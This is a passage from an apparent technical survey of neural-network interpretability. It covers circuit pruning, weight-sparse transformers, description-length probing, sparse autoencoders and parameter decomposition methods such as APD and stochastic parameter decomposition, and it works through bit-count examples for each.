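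Larger circuits were not always more reliable, though. When circuits were instead required to tolerate any realistic values in the left-out neurons, the proven circuits averaged 17.0 neurons. Circuits found by setting the left-out neurons to zero averaged 20.0 neurons, and those found by setting them to their average values averaged 19.2, but little more than half of those circuits met the requirement. All of these were small image networks, and the programs that supply the proofs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

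### Training a network to have small circuits

Researchers can also favor small circuits when they train a network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

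They then pruned each model for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They froze each deleted unit at its average activation and looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a target level of performance. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's size depends on the unit counted. It involves one layer of neurons and one attention head. Counting individual neurons and the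 channels inside the head gives four parts, which use 9 of their 41 connections. At the finest level, which also counts each place where a part reads from or writes to the model's shared memory, the circuit has 12 nodes.

Gao and colleagues also found some evidence that a small circuit can be accurate as well as easy to follow. One of their models chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In the circuit they extracted, an attention head estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. The explanation therefore predicted an error on inputs that were not used to find it, which a merely convenient explanation would be unlikely to do.

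Dense models of similar ability made the same error, which suggests that they may use a related method. This does not show that a small circuit in a dense model is the true one. Sparse training discourages mechanisms that need many connections, so a preference for small circuits matches how the sparse models were trained, but ordinary training has no such constraint. Even in the sparse models, the pruning method left some nodes that did almost nothing, and the researchers removed them by hand. Interpreting a circuit took them about a day, including this clean-up and experiments to check their descriptions of the nodes.

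Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. To partly address this, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned mappings between their activations, so that a sparse model could stand in for the dense one. They describe the results as preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable one at a time. The dense models used for comparison had far fewer such weights.

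## Codes for a network's activations: probes and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers describe a network's activations in terms other than its neurons, heads and connections. Some want to know whether the activations carry a particular kind of information, such as a word's part of speech. Others suspect that single neurons mix unrelated concepts and look for better units. In both cases, many descriptions fit the same activations, and researchers have used description length to choose among them.

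### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, while the network stays unchanged. A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself, though researchers used to take high accuracy as a sign that the activations encode the property. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained a probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with each word.

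Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran this check on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 tags and about 950,000 words of training text. On ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe got 96.3% of the random tags right and only 93.7% of the real ones. Random tags are easier in one respect, because a word always has the same one, whereas "run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Still, judging by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode random tags better than parts of speech.

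### Sending the labels in blocks

Voita and Titov asked instead how many bits it takes to send the tags to someone who already has the activations. Their main method, the online code, is a prequential code, so the sender and receiver train identical copies of the probe and never transmit its weights. The tags go in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without any model, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each.
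2. Both train a probe on those tags.
3. The sender encodes the next 0.1% using the probe's predictions. A tag to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6.
4. Both train a new probe on all the tags sent so far. The blocks then roughly double in size, and the last one contains half the data.

With *K* possible tags and *t*₁ tags in the first block, the total length is

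*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(tags in block *i* + 1),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If the activations reveal the tags through a simple pattern, the probe finds it early and most of the data is cheap to send. If the probe has to memorise the tags word by word, it keeps paying for words it hasn't met.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy (real / random tags) | Thousands of bits (real / random tags) |
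|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

The real tags have a much shorter code than the random tags on every layer, including the one where accuracy favored the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Accuracy gave the wrong answer for eight of them, and description length for none. They also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for those that need little precision. It gave similar results and also pruned unneeded neurons. On the bottom layer, the two hidden layers of the probe for real tags shrank to 33 and 49 neurons, while those of the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137.

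However, a short code does not show that training put the information there. In a second experiment, on a larger set of texts, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained bottom layer and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. Encoding part-of-speech tags took 462,000 bits using the bottom layer, 294,000 using the random layers and 192,000 using the first trained layer above the bottom. The random layers therefore achieved about 62% of the trained layer's reduction in code length relative to the bottom layer. They blend each word with its neighbours, and even an arbitrary blend gives a probe some information about context.

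### Choosing a probe by its evidence

Many researchers preferred linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, because such simple probes seemed unable to compute much themselves. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, used Bayesian evidence to choose the probe. They calculated the evidence for each pairing of a representation with a probe design, and judged each representation by its best pairing. The Occam factor penalises a probe that could have fitted almost any labels, so researchers don't have to fix the probe's size in advance. They note that, for a probabilistic model, this criterion is equivalent to Voita and Titov's.

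Across 28 language tasks, random vectors never beat trained representations. On tasks about single words or pairs of words, the best probe for a trained representation usually had at least one hidden layer, so linear probes were often too simple. They could also be too complex for the activations of BERT, another language model from 2018, where a linear probe overfitted unless training pushed its weights towards zero. A more complex representation was not always better. An older method called fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, beat BERT on every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest this is because Turkish builds words from many small pieces, which fastText represents directly.

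Description-length probes have since become a standard tool. Both *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describe how to implement them and say that variational codes often give much looser estimates than online ones. Donoway and colleagues apply the same online code to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. From the online code length, they subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples. The difference measures how much the model learned that carries over to new data. They aim to tell whether fine-tuning taught the model a capability or only drew out one it already had. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) criticises evidence-based probing for reducing a representation's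 bias towards a task to one number, which isn't enough to distinguish between rival accounts of where the bias came from.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network that takes another network's activations and approximates them using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. The SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by a strength and adds up the results. L0 is the number of features active on one input, usually averaged over many inputs.

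Researchers usually train SAEs to keep both the reconstruction error and L0 low. They use L0 as a cheap substitute for interpretability, because they can't ask people to rate features at every step of training. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that it is better to count bits. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who has the dictionary. If the dictionary has *D* features and each strength takes *B* bits, the description length (DL) for one token (a word or piece of a word) is at most about

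DL = L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*).

The log₂ *D* bits identify which feature is active, and the *B* bits encode how strongly. A larger dictionary usually lets the SAE reach the same accuracy with fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an existing SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes, using 7 bits for each number.

| Description of GPT-2's activations | Numbers or features sent | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
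|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the one-entry extreme, which is 7 times the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry. Their formula adds 7 and 1,999 rather than multiplying them, so the table uses the sum. This moves the one-entry extreme from last place to second, and the SAE still has the shortest code.

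The comparison is rough. As Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, the SAE captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the extremes lose nothing. The formula also wastes bits on the order of the active features, and leaving out the order would reduce the SAE's figure to about 1,100 bits. The figures also exclude the bits needed to send the dictionary, which is reasonable for 25,000 features used across a huge number of tokens, but not for a dictionary with about 10⁶⁰² entries.

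### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Their procedure begins with a tolerance for reconstruction error. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, all with about the same error, and rounded the features' strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably increasing it, to about 5 bits each. They then calculated the description length from how often each feature took each value, and looked for the minimum. The SAEs fell into three regimes:

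- With a large dictionary and very few active features, the features looked like whole digits from the training set. Naming the active ones took many bits.
- With a small dictionary and many active features, the features looked like small fragments or diffuse patterns. Stating all their strengths took many bits.
- The shortest codes lay in between. Their features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

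Minimising L0 alone would have favoured features that represent whole digits, which amount to a list of memorised examples. Strokes are more sensible features, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged this by looking at them, and handwritten digits have no agreed list of true parts to check against. The researchers do not guarantee that an SAE's features are the factors that generated the data.

### When two features should become three

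SAEs with larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Some splits capture a real distinction, while others produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. L0 and description length can give different answers about whether a split is worthwhile.

Suppose that concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE could have one feature for each. It could also have three features that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The two versions rebuild exactly the same activations. If a feature is either on or off and is on with probability *p*, sending its state takes an average of

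*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. Two features cost 2*H*(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input. The three exclusive features are on 9%, 9% and 1% of the time, so they cost 2*H*(0.09) + *H*(0.01) = 0.954 bits. The three have the lower L0, 0.19 against 0.20, because "both" replaces two active features with one. So L0 favours the split and description length doesn't.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two features | L0, three | Bits, two features | Bits, three |
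|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If the concepts occur together on 8% of inputs, splitting gives both a lower bit count and a lower L0. The bit counts are equal when the concepts occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, and below that splitting takes more bits. L0 is lower with splitting however rare the combination is.

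This result, which seems to offer a principled way to decide which features are real, depends on encoding each feature separately. A sender who encodes all the features together only has to distinguish four cases: neither concept, A only, B only, or both. These cases are the same for either set of features, so the description length is also the same, and two features and three are tied again. The length is 0.938 bits when the concepts are independent and 0.680 bits when they coincide on 8% of inputs.

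Ayonrinde and colleagues encode features separately because they require that a person be able to understand each feature without considering the others. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs. This is a good reason to want separate features, but it concerns the reader's needs. The preference for two features over three therefore shows which description is easier to use, but gives little evidence about which one the network follows.

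A code can also be shorter if it uses the fact that one concept contains another. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Coding "animal" and "bird" as separate features takes 0.755 bits per input. An SAE can reduce this to 0.573 bits, and lower L0 from 0.15 to 0.10, by learning a "bird" feature that also includes the animal direction and an "animal" feature that stays off whenever a bird appears. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it misleads anyone who takes the second feature to mean "animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending "bird or not" only when "animal" is on. This takes 0.569 bits, slightly less than the absorbed version, and keeps both concepts whole. Minimizing description length therefore avoids absorption here only if the code has the hierarchy built in. With the ordinary code for SAEs, it favors absorption, just as minimizing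 L0 does.

### Too few active features

Artificial data makes it easy to check whether a sparse code finds the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned mixed several true ones. The mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features when also limited to 5 at a time, so the mixing was not simply a training failure. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error at that sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

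Description length doesn't necessarily avoid the mistake. If the tolerance allows an error of 2.73, the wrong dictionary meets it with 5 active features. The true dictionary needs more than 5, so its code is longer by the formula above. With a tolerance close to zero, the true dictionary should have the shorter code. The choice between them therefore depends on how much error the researcher accepts, and for a real network nobody knows the right amount.

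*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) explains why an SAE can do better by mixing concepts in one feature. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of inputs and occur together on 8%, and the SAE has only one feature to spare for them. A feature that represents A alone is on for 10% of inputs and misses B on 10%. A feature that represents both, and switches on only when both are present, is on for 8% of inputs and makes an error on 4%, where one concept appears without the other. The mixed feature is therefore both sparser and more accurate. More generally, the paper proves in a simplified model that whenever the most accurate SAE with a given number of active features mixes concepts, an SAE with one concept per feature must either activate more features or have a larger error. The size of this penalty depends on how often concepts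 occur together, which is a property of the data.

They also checked nine common SAE metrics on public SAEs for the language model Gemma, and none clearly moved as this trade-off predicts. A popular automated score, in which a language model judges how well a written description fits a feature, moved opposite to the prediction in 89% of the comparisons for one type of SAE. But the theorem concerns the best possible SAE within each limit, and the check compared particular trained ones, so flaws in the metrics may not fully explain the mismatch.

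SAEs trained on real language models probably often have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The features were most useful for detecting labelled concepts at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also say that description length can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it is only comparable between SAEs with nearly equal error. Cutting L0 from 200 to 100 halves the formula's result but also increases the error, so the two SAEs can't be compared this way.

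Larger artificial tests give mixed support to short codes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark with known features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. One type of SAE, which picks features one after another to fit what is still unexplained, achieved better reconstruction by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for four other designs on this benchmark. TopK, with 20 active features, explained 89.7% of the variation and scored 0.644 for similarity to the true features, where 1 is perfect. BatchTopK, with 100 active features, explained 89.1% but scored only 0.489. If their dictionaries were the same size, TopK had the shorter code, and Ayonrinde and colleagues' rule, which calls for this comparison, would have correctly led to choosing it. However, two designs on one benchmark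 are weak evidence.

### Description length applied to a vision model

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran their full selection procedure only on the digits. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used description length to compare codes for DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They asked whether a feature should be a single direction, as in an ordinary SAE, or a block of several directions that switch on together. For example, a block could represent the angle of a curve as a position on a circle, while an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each range of angles.

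They couldn't settle the matter by reconstruction quality, because it improved whenever they made the blocks larger, the dictionary wider or the code less sparse. So they added up the bits for which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and each input's share of the dictionary. Counting the error in bits partly answers the objection about L0, since any error a sparser code leaves now adds to its total. They based their error tolerance on a test in which they degraded DINOv3's activations until its performance on practical tasks suffered. Image classification could tolerate losing about 20% of the variation, but depth estimation could tolerate only about 10%.

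Blocks save the most bits on the first item, naming the active directions. Naming 24 active directions out of 30,000 takes about 278 bits. If the directions come in blocks of three, naming 8 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 91 bits. Larger blocks leave less error but require sending more values. The shortest codes had blocks of two to four directions, and they beat the ordinary SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of 16 directions, the blocks effectively used only about three on average, which suggests that the result is not only an artifact of the code.

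On artificial data built from known circles, spheres and similar shapes, the block methods captured 93% to 97% of each shape's variation, while an ordinary SAE captured about 53%. That data had exactly the structure that blocks assume, so the test shows how the methods perform when the assumption is right, but not whether it is right for DINOv3's concepts. The true features of DINOv3 are unknown. The description lengths therefore support blocks over single directions as a summary of the activations, but they don't confirm that blocks are the units the model itself uses.

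### Whether the network uses the features

The digit experiment shows that a short code need not explain a network. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained those SAEs on images, so there was no network to explain, and the strokes describe regularities in handwriting. Activations also carry many regularities from the data, and an SAE can compress the activations well by finding those regularities, even if no later layer uses them.

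Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for a stricter test, in which the tolerance applies to the network's performance. The researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse its predictions become. This shows whether the reconstruction as a whole preserves the information the network relies on, but not that the network uses the individual features. The two-feature and three-feature versions above reconstruct identical activations, so the network's output would be the same with either, and no test of this kind could distinguish them.

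Altering one feature at a time is more informative. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, which tested an extreme form of short code. They allowed each feature to be only on or off, which reduces *B* in the formula above to zero. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the error rose, and some features now fired on more than half of all tokens and made no sense to a reader. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fired, the on-off versions were slightly less interpretable than ordinary ones. They suspect that these very frequent features carry the information previously held in the features' strengths.

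They then grouped features by how well a written description predicted each feature's firing, with about the same total number of firings in each group, and removed one group at a time. Removing any group harmed the language model's predictions by nearly the same amount, except for two groups whose descriptions predicted firing very well, which mattered more. Over most of the range, then, how easily a reader could understand a feature was almost unrelated to how much the model depended on it.

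A network may not use a feature as a single unit, even if removing it does damage. Removing a "both A and B" feature takes away the A and B directions together, which would damage a network that uses the two separately as well as one that responds to their combination. These networks differ in the weights of their later layers, which a code for activations does not describe.

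## Splitting a network's weights into few and simple components

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into a sum of components, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. It defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of the network's behaviour per input, averaged over the training data. Description length is more often used to compare finished explanations. Here it is part of the definition of a mechanism, so a short description can't also be evidence that the components are real. That evidence has to come from ablations, or from networks whose mechanisms are already known.

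Each component has one number for every weight in the network, and the components have to add up to the weights. A weight of 0.7 might be split into 0.5 in one component and 0.2 in another. A component can therefore involve parts of many neurons in several layers, and the same neuron can take part in many components.

### What a component costs in bits

The weights between two layers form a matrix. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It computes a single weighted sum of the incoming activations and passes that number to each neuron in the next layer, scaled by a separate factor for each neuron. Any other matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

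Suppose a network has *C* components, all of rank one, and it takes α bits to record how strongly a component affects the output on a given input. Recording this for every component takes *C*α bits. If few components are active, meaning they affect the output, it is shorter to list only those, as in the code for SAEs. Each active component then takes log₂ *C* bits to identify and α bits for its strength. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of 20 active components takes 20 × (10 + 8) = 360 bits.

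Some mechanisms may need more than one rank. If two rank-one parts are always active together, naming each of them wastes log₂ *C* bits, and it is shorter to treat them as one component of rank two. The general formula is

length for one input = sum over active components of (log₂ *C* + α × rank),

where "rank" is the component's total over all the weight matrices. The ideal objective of Braun and colleagues adds a penalty for any gap between the network's weights and the sum of the components. Like the bit counts for SAEs, it leaves out the cost of writing down the components themselves.

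### How α decides what counts as one mechanism

Suppose that two rank-one parts are each active on 10% of inputs, and that both are active on a share *q* of inputs. With 1,024 components, keeping them separate costs an average of

0.2 × (10 + α) bits per input.

A merged component is active whenever either part is, so it costs

(0.2 − *q*) × (10 + 2α) bits per input.

Merging is cheaper if *q* is greater than 0.2α / (10 + 2α).

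| α | Merge if both parts are active on more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% of inputs |
| 8 | 6.2% |
| 32 | 8.6% |
| 128 | 9.6% |

Two parts of the same network that coincide on 7.5% of inputs therefore count as one mechanism if α is 8 and two if α is 32. At α = 0, everything merges back into the original network. As α grows without limit, only rank-one components remain. The threshold for merging also depends on the total number of components. With about a million instead of 1,024, the threshold at α = 8 falls to 4.4%, because names are longer and merging saves more.

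Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. Two researchers who pick different values can still agree about every rank-one part and when it is active, which limits the harm done by the choice. But they will disagree about how many mechanisms the network has, and description length can't be used to decide who is right.

### Components that add up but explain nothing

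A few components can sum to a network's weights even if none of them explains how the network works. Braun and colleagues describe how to construct such a set. Most of the components are the weights of specialist networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it. The last component is the original weights minus the sum of the specialists' weights. Together the components sum exactly to the original weights, and a single specialist is enough on any input.

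The smallest version has one weight, equal to 2, so the network doubles its input. We can split the weight into components X = 2, Y = 2 and Z = −2, and label X as active on half of the inputs, Y as active on the other half, and Z as never active. The component labelled active then always gives the right output on its own.

Description length can even favour a false description of this kind. With α = 8, a genuine mechanism of rank two in a network with 1,024 components takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits to describe whenever it is active. Someone could replace it with many rank-one pieces, each made to give the right result for one particular incoming activation. Only one piece would be active at a time, and describing it would take log₂ *C* + 8 bits, where *C* is the total number of components in the network. The false description is therefore shorter as long as *C* is less than 262,144.

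A stricter test of what "inactive" means, rather than the preference for short descriptions, rules out these false splits. The output must stay the same when any or all of the inactive components are switched off, wholly or partly. The split into X, Y and Z fails because, on an input where only X is supposed to matter, leaving Y on with X gives a weight of 4, and leaving Z on with X gives a weight of 0. The specialised rank-one pieces also fail, because any that stay on add to the output.

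### The five-neuron network again

The stricter test also breaks the tie between the two accounts of exclusive-or. The weights of the five-neuron network split into four rank-one components:

- one reads A − B and writes it to *r*, and its negative to *s*
- one reads A + B and writes it to *t*
- one reads *r* + *s* and writes it to *p*, and its negative to *q*
- one reads *t* and writes it to both *p* and *q*

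The network needs only the component that reads A − B and the one that reads *r* + *s* when A and B differ, and none of the four components when they are equal. On (1, 1), *t* adds the same amount to *p* and *q*, so ablating the components involving *t* by any amount leaves *p* − *q* at zero. The methods in this section leave constants, such as the −1 in *t*, in place. This split passes every combination of ablations, and no split into single-layer parts could use fewer components, because an output of 1 requires at least one from each layer.

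The shortest description therefore matches the one-sided account and treats all the machinery around *t* as idle. It leaves out the activity of *t*, *p* and *q* on (1, 1) because the test checks only the final output, and because the component that reads *t* combines two effects that cancel. If each effect had its own component, the network would need at least the one that writes to *q*, since removing it alone would change the answer on (1, 1) to 1. The combined component takes fewer bits because it is never active.

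Requiring *p* and *q* to keep their original values would make the components involving *t* necessary again. Braun and colleagues add such a requirement in some experiments, since matching outputs alone may allow components that compute the same answers differently from the original network. But they don't apply it to every hidden activation. In theories of how a network packs many mechanisms into few neurons, unused mechanisms add a little noise to the hidden activations, and later steps filter it out. Matching every activation exactly would count that noise as part of the mechanism. Braun and colleagues describe the right balance between these two risks as an open problem.

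### Turning the formula into a training method

Training adjusts the components in small steps, so it can't directly minimise the number of active components or their rank, which change only in whole numbers. Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), instead uses three penalties that change smoothly.

The penalty for parameter faithfulness, the requirement that the components sum to the weights, is the average squared difference between that sum and the weights. For minimality, APD estimates how much removing each component would change the output on each input, then runs the network with only a fixed number of the most influential components. The penalty is the difference between the resulting output and the original. For simplicity, APD penalises the sum of the singular values of each component's matrices, usually after raising each value to a power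 slightly below 1. Singular values are the strengths of the rank-one pieces in a standard decomposition of a matrix, and the number of nonzero values is the matrix's rank. The penalty pushes the weak values towards zero.

APD doesn't run the strict ablation test during training because there are far too many combinations to try. Instead, it uses gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, to estimate the effect of removing a component. These estimates can be badly wrong, for instance when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one word, so that a tiny change has almost no effect.

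### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

The first test used a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. The model is trained to compress its inputs into a smaller number of hidden values and then reconstruct the inputs. Each input is active only 5% of the time, and when just one is active, the network needs only the column of weights attached to it, so these columns are good candidates for the true mechanisms. With 5 inputs and 2 hidden values, standard ways of factoring a matrix can find at most two components, so they can't recover all five columns.

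APD recovered them. Its components scored 0.998 with 5 inputs and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden values, where 1 means pointing in exactly the right direction. But the components were about 11% and 7% too small, respectively. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which rewards small weights, conflicted with accuracy.

In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions, one per input. It spread each function over several neurons, and each neuron served several functions. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers ablated half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the component for the active input was still on, but changed a great deal otherwise. Some components also carried part of a second function, more often when the neurons were divided between two layers.

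The results depended on how many components APD kept active. The data had one active input on average. Keeping an average of 1.28 components active spread some functions over several components, while keeping 1 active produced more components that each handled two functions in full. For a real network, nobody knows the right number in advance.

The most demanding test used a hand-coded network that computes four wave-shaped functions, each with its own ten neurons, so the right answer is known. APD did badly. Small changes in the settings made large differences, and the published result is the best-looking of many runs. Even in that run, some weights that belonged to two of the functions ended up in other components. One possible reason is that APD adds up ranks layer by layer, so it penalises a mechanism spread over two layers more than one that does the same computation in a single layer.

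### Ablating at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can group into components afterwards. A small extra network predicts each subcomponent's importance *g* on the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its *g* and 1, runs the network, and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with *g* = 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on, so over many training steps the method samples the combinations that the strict test requires. A further penalty pushes every *g* towards zero.

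In practice, that last penalty trades some accuracy for brevity, because trained networks contain small interference effects. If arithmetic were exact and unused mechanisms had no effect on the output, the penalty could be arbitrarily small, and simplicity would only break ties among decompositions that had already passed every ablation.

On the Elhage model, the new method recovered the directions to three decimal places and the sizes to within about 1%. It also succeeded where APD had failed, on a variant with an extra layer that copies the hidden values. When this variant had 5 inputs and 2 hidden values, the method found five subcomponents for the inputs and two for the copying layer, although 20 were available for each matrix. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower features.

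For the network with 50 neurons, both methods found one component per function in the weights going into the neurons, but their results differed for the weights coming out. There, APD found about 100 components, whereas the new method found 50 subcomponents that nearly always act together and so amount to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because of the number of components it kept active. They had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, so the "known" mechanism for half of this network came partly from the method being tested.

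If they are right, the true description is much longer than the false one. With α = 8, a component of rank 50 takes at least 400 bits on every input, while one of 100 rank-one components takes about 15. APD's answer would score far better on the formula alone, and only the ablations are evidence against it.

The results still depend on the size of the penalty on importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too low, a single input activated many subcomponents. When they set it too high, the rank-50 component broke up into roughly one piece per input, much like APD's result. The importance values also fell well below 1 and the output error rose, so a researcher who didn't know the correct decomposition would have signs that something was wrong. With neurons spread over two or three layers, the results also varied with the random starting point.

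In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained a small transformer on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end. The task is to name the token that followed its first appearance. The network has to solve this in two steps. First, it records at each of these following tokens that the special token came just before. Then, at the final special token, it uses that record to locate the following token and copy its identity. The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six attention matrices each needed a single subcomponent, and the sixth, which carries the identity of one of 128 tokens, needed 11.

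The outputs matched the original's almost exactly, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably. That may be harmless, since most positions in that layer don't affect the answer. Christensen and Smith comment that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in transformers this small, and most of their evidence comes from ablations.

They also found a case where minimality conflicted with accuracy. When they decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's, most of the model was unused. Training could turn the unused parts into a new circuit, smaller than the one GPT-2 uses. It would score well on minimality but describe a computation that GPT-2 doesn't perform. To prevent this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that each replaced layer had to work with original ones.

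### A language model with 67 million weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Decompositions trained with random ablations had looked good on average, but a deliberate search could find ablations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds a second optimiser to the training, which searches for the most damaging ablations it can find, and the decomposition has to withstand them.

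The method also measures simplicity differently, because low rank turned out not to be enough. Two or more unrelated mechanisms can add up to a rank-one matrix, and in one theoretical construction eight do. If the network rarely uses these mechanisms at the same time, counting active subcomponents gives no reason to separate them. The researchers therefore added a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent used on half of the inputs than for two used on a quarter each. Their reasoning is that errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more inputs, so its weights must be described more precisely, which takes more bits.

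The decomposition covered 24 weight matrices and ended with 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. With all the subcomponents active, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original model did 82% of the way through its training. With only those marked as important for each token, it did as well as the original did 12% of the way through. These smaller sets therefore keep the general character of the model's behaviour but lose much of its skill.

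The researchers compared the method with transcoders, counting active parts in three different ways. At the same sparsity, the decomposition harmed the model's predictions less under all three counts. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the decomposition had been trained on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When both were trained on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did worse than the decomposition on objectives they had not been trained on.

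The researchers got a clearer result by running the decomposition with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. The stable count is evidence, though not proof, that the subcomponents are the real mechanisms, because a method that only produced convenient pieces would probably have used more of them when more were available.

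The subcomponents also differ from the units that circuit researchers usually count, such as attention heads. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent words through several heads at once. Ablating one member of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. In a circuit made of whole heads, this mechanism would be several parts, and each part would also include that head's other functions.

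The researchers also made a simple edit to one subcomponent that was active on emoticons, so that the model would predict the letter "o" there. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. They had picked the example because it looked easy, and a standard fine-tuning method did better. Still, their account of the subcomponent let them correctly predict what changing it would do.

### Grouping subcomponents

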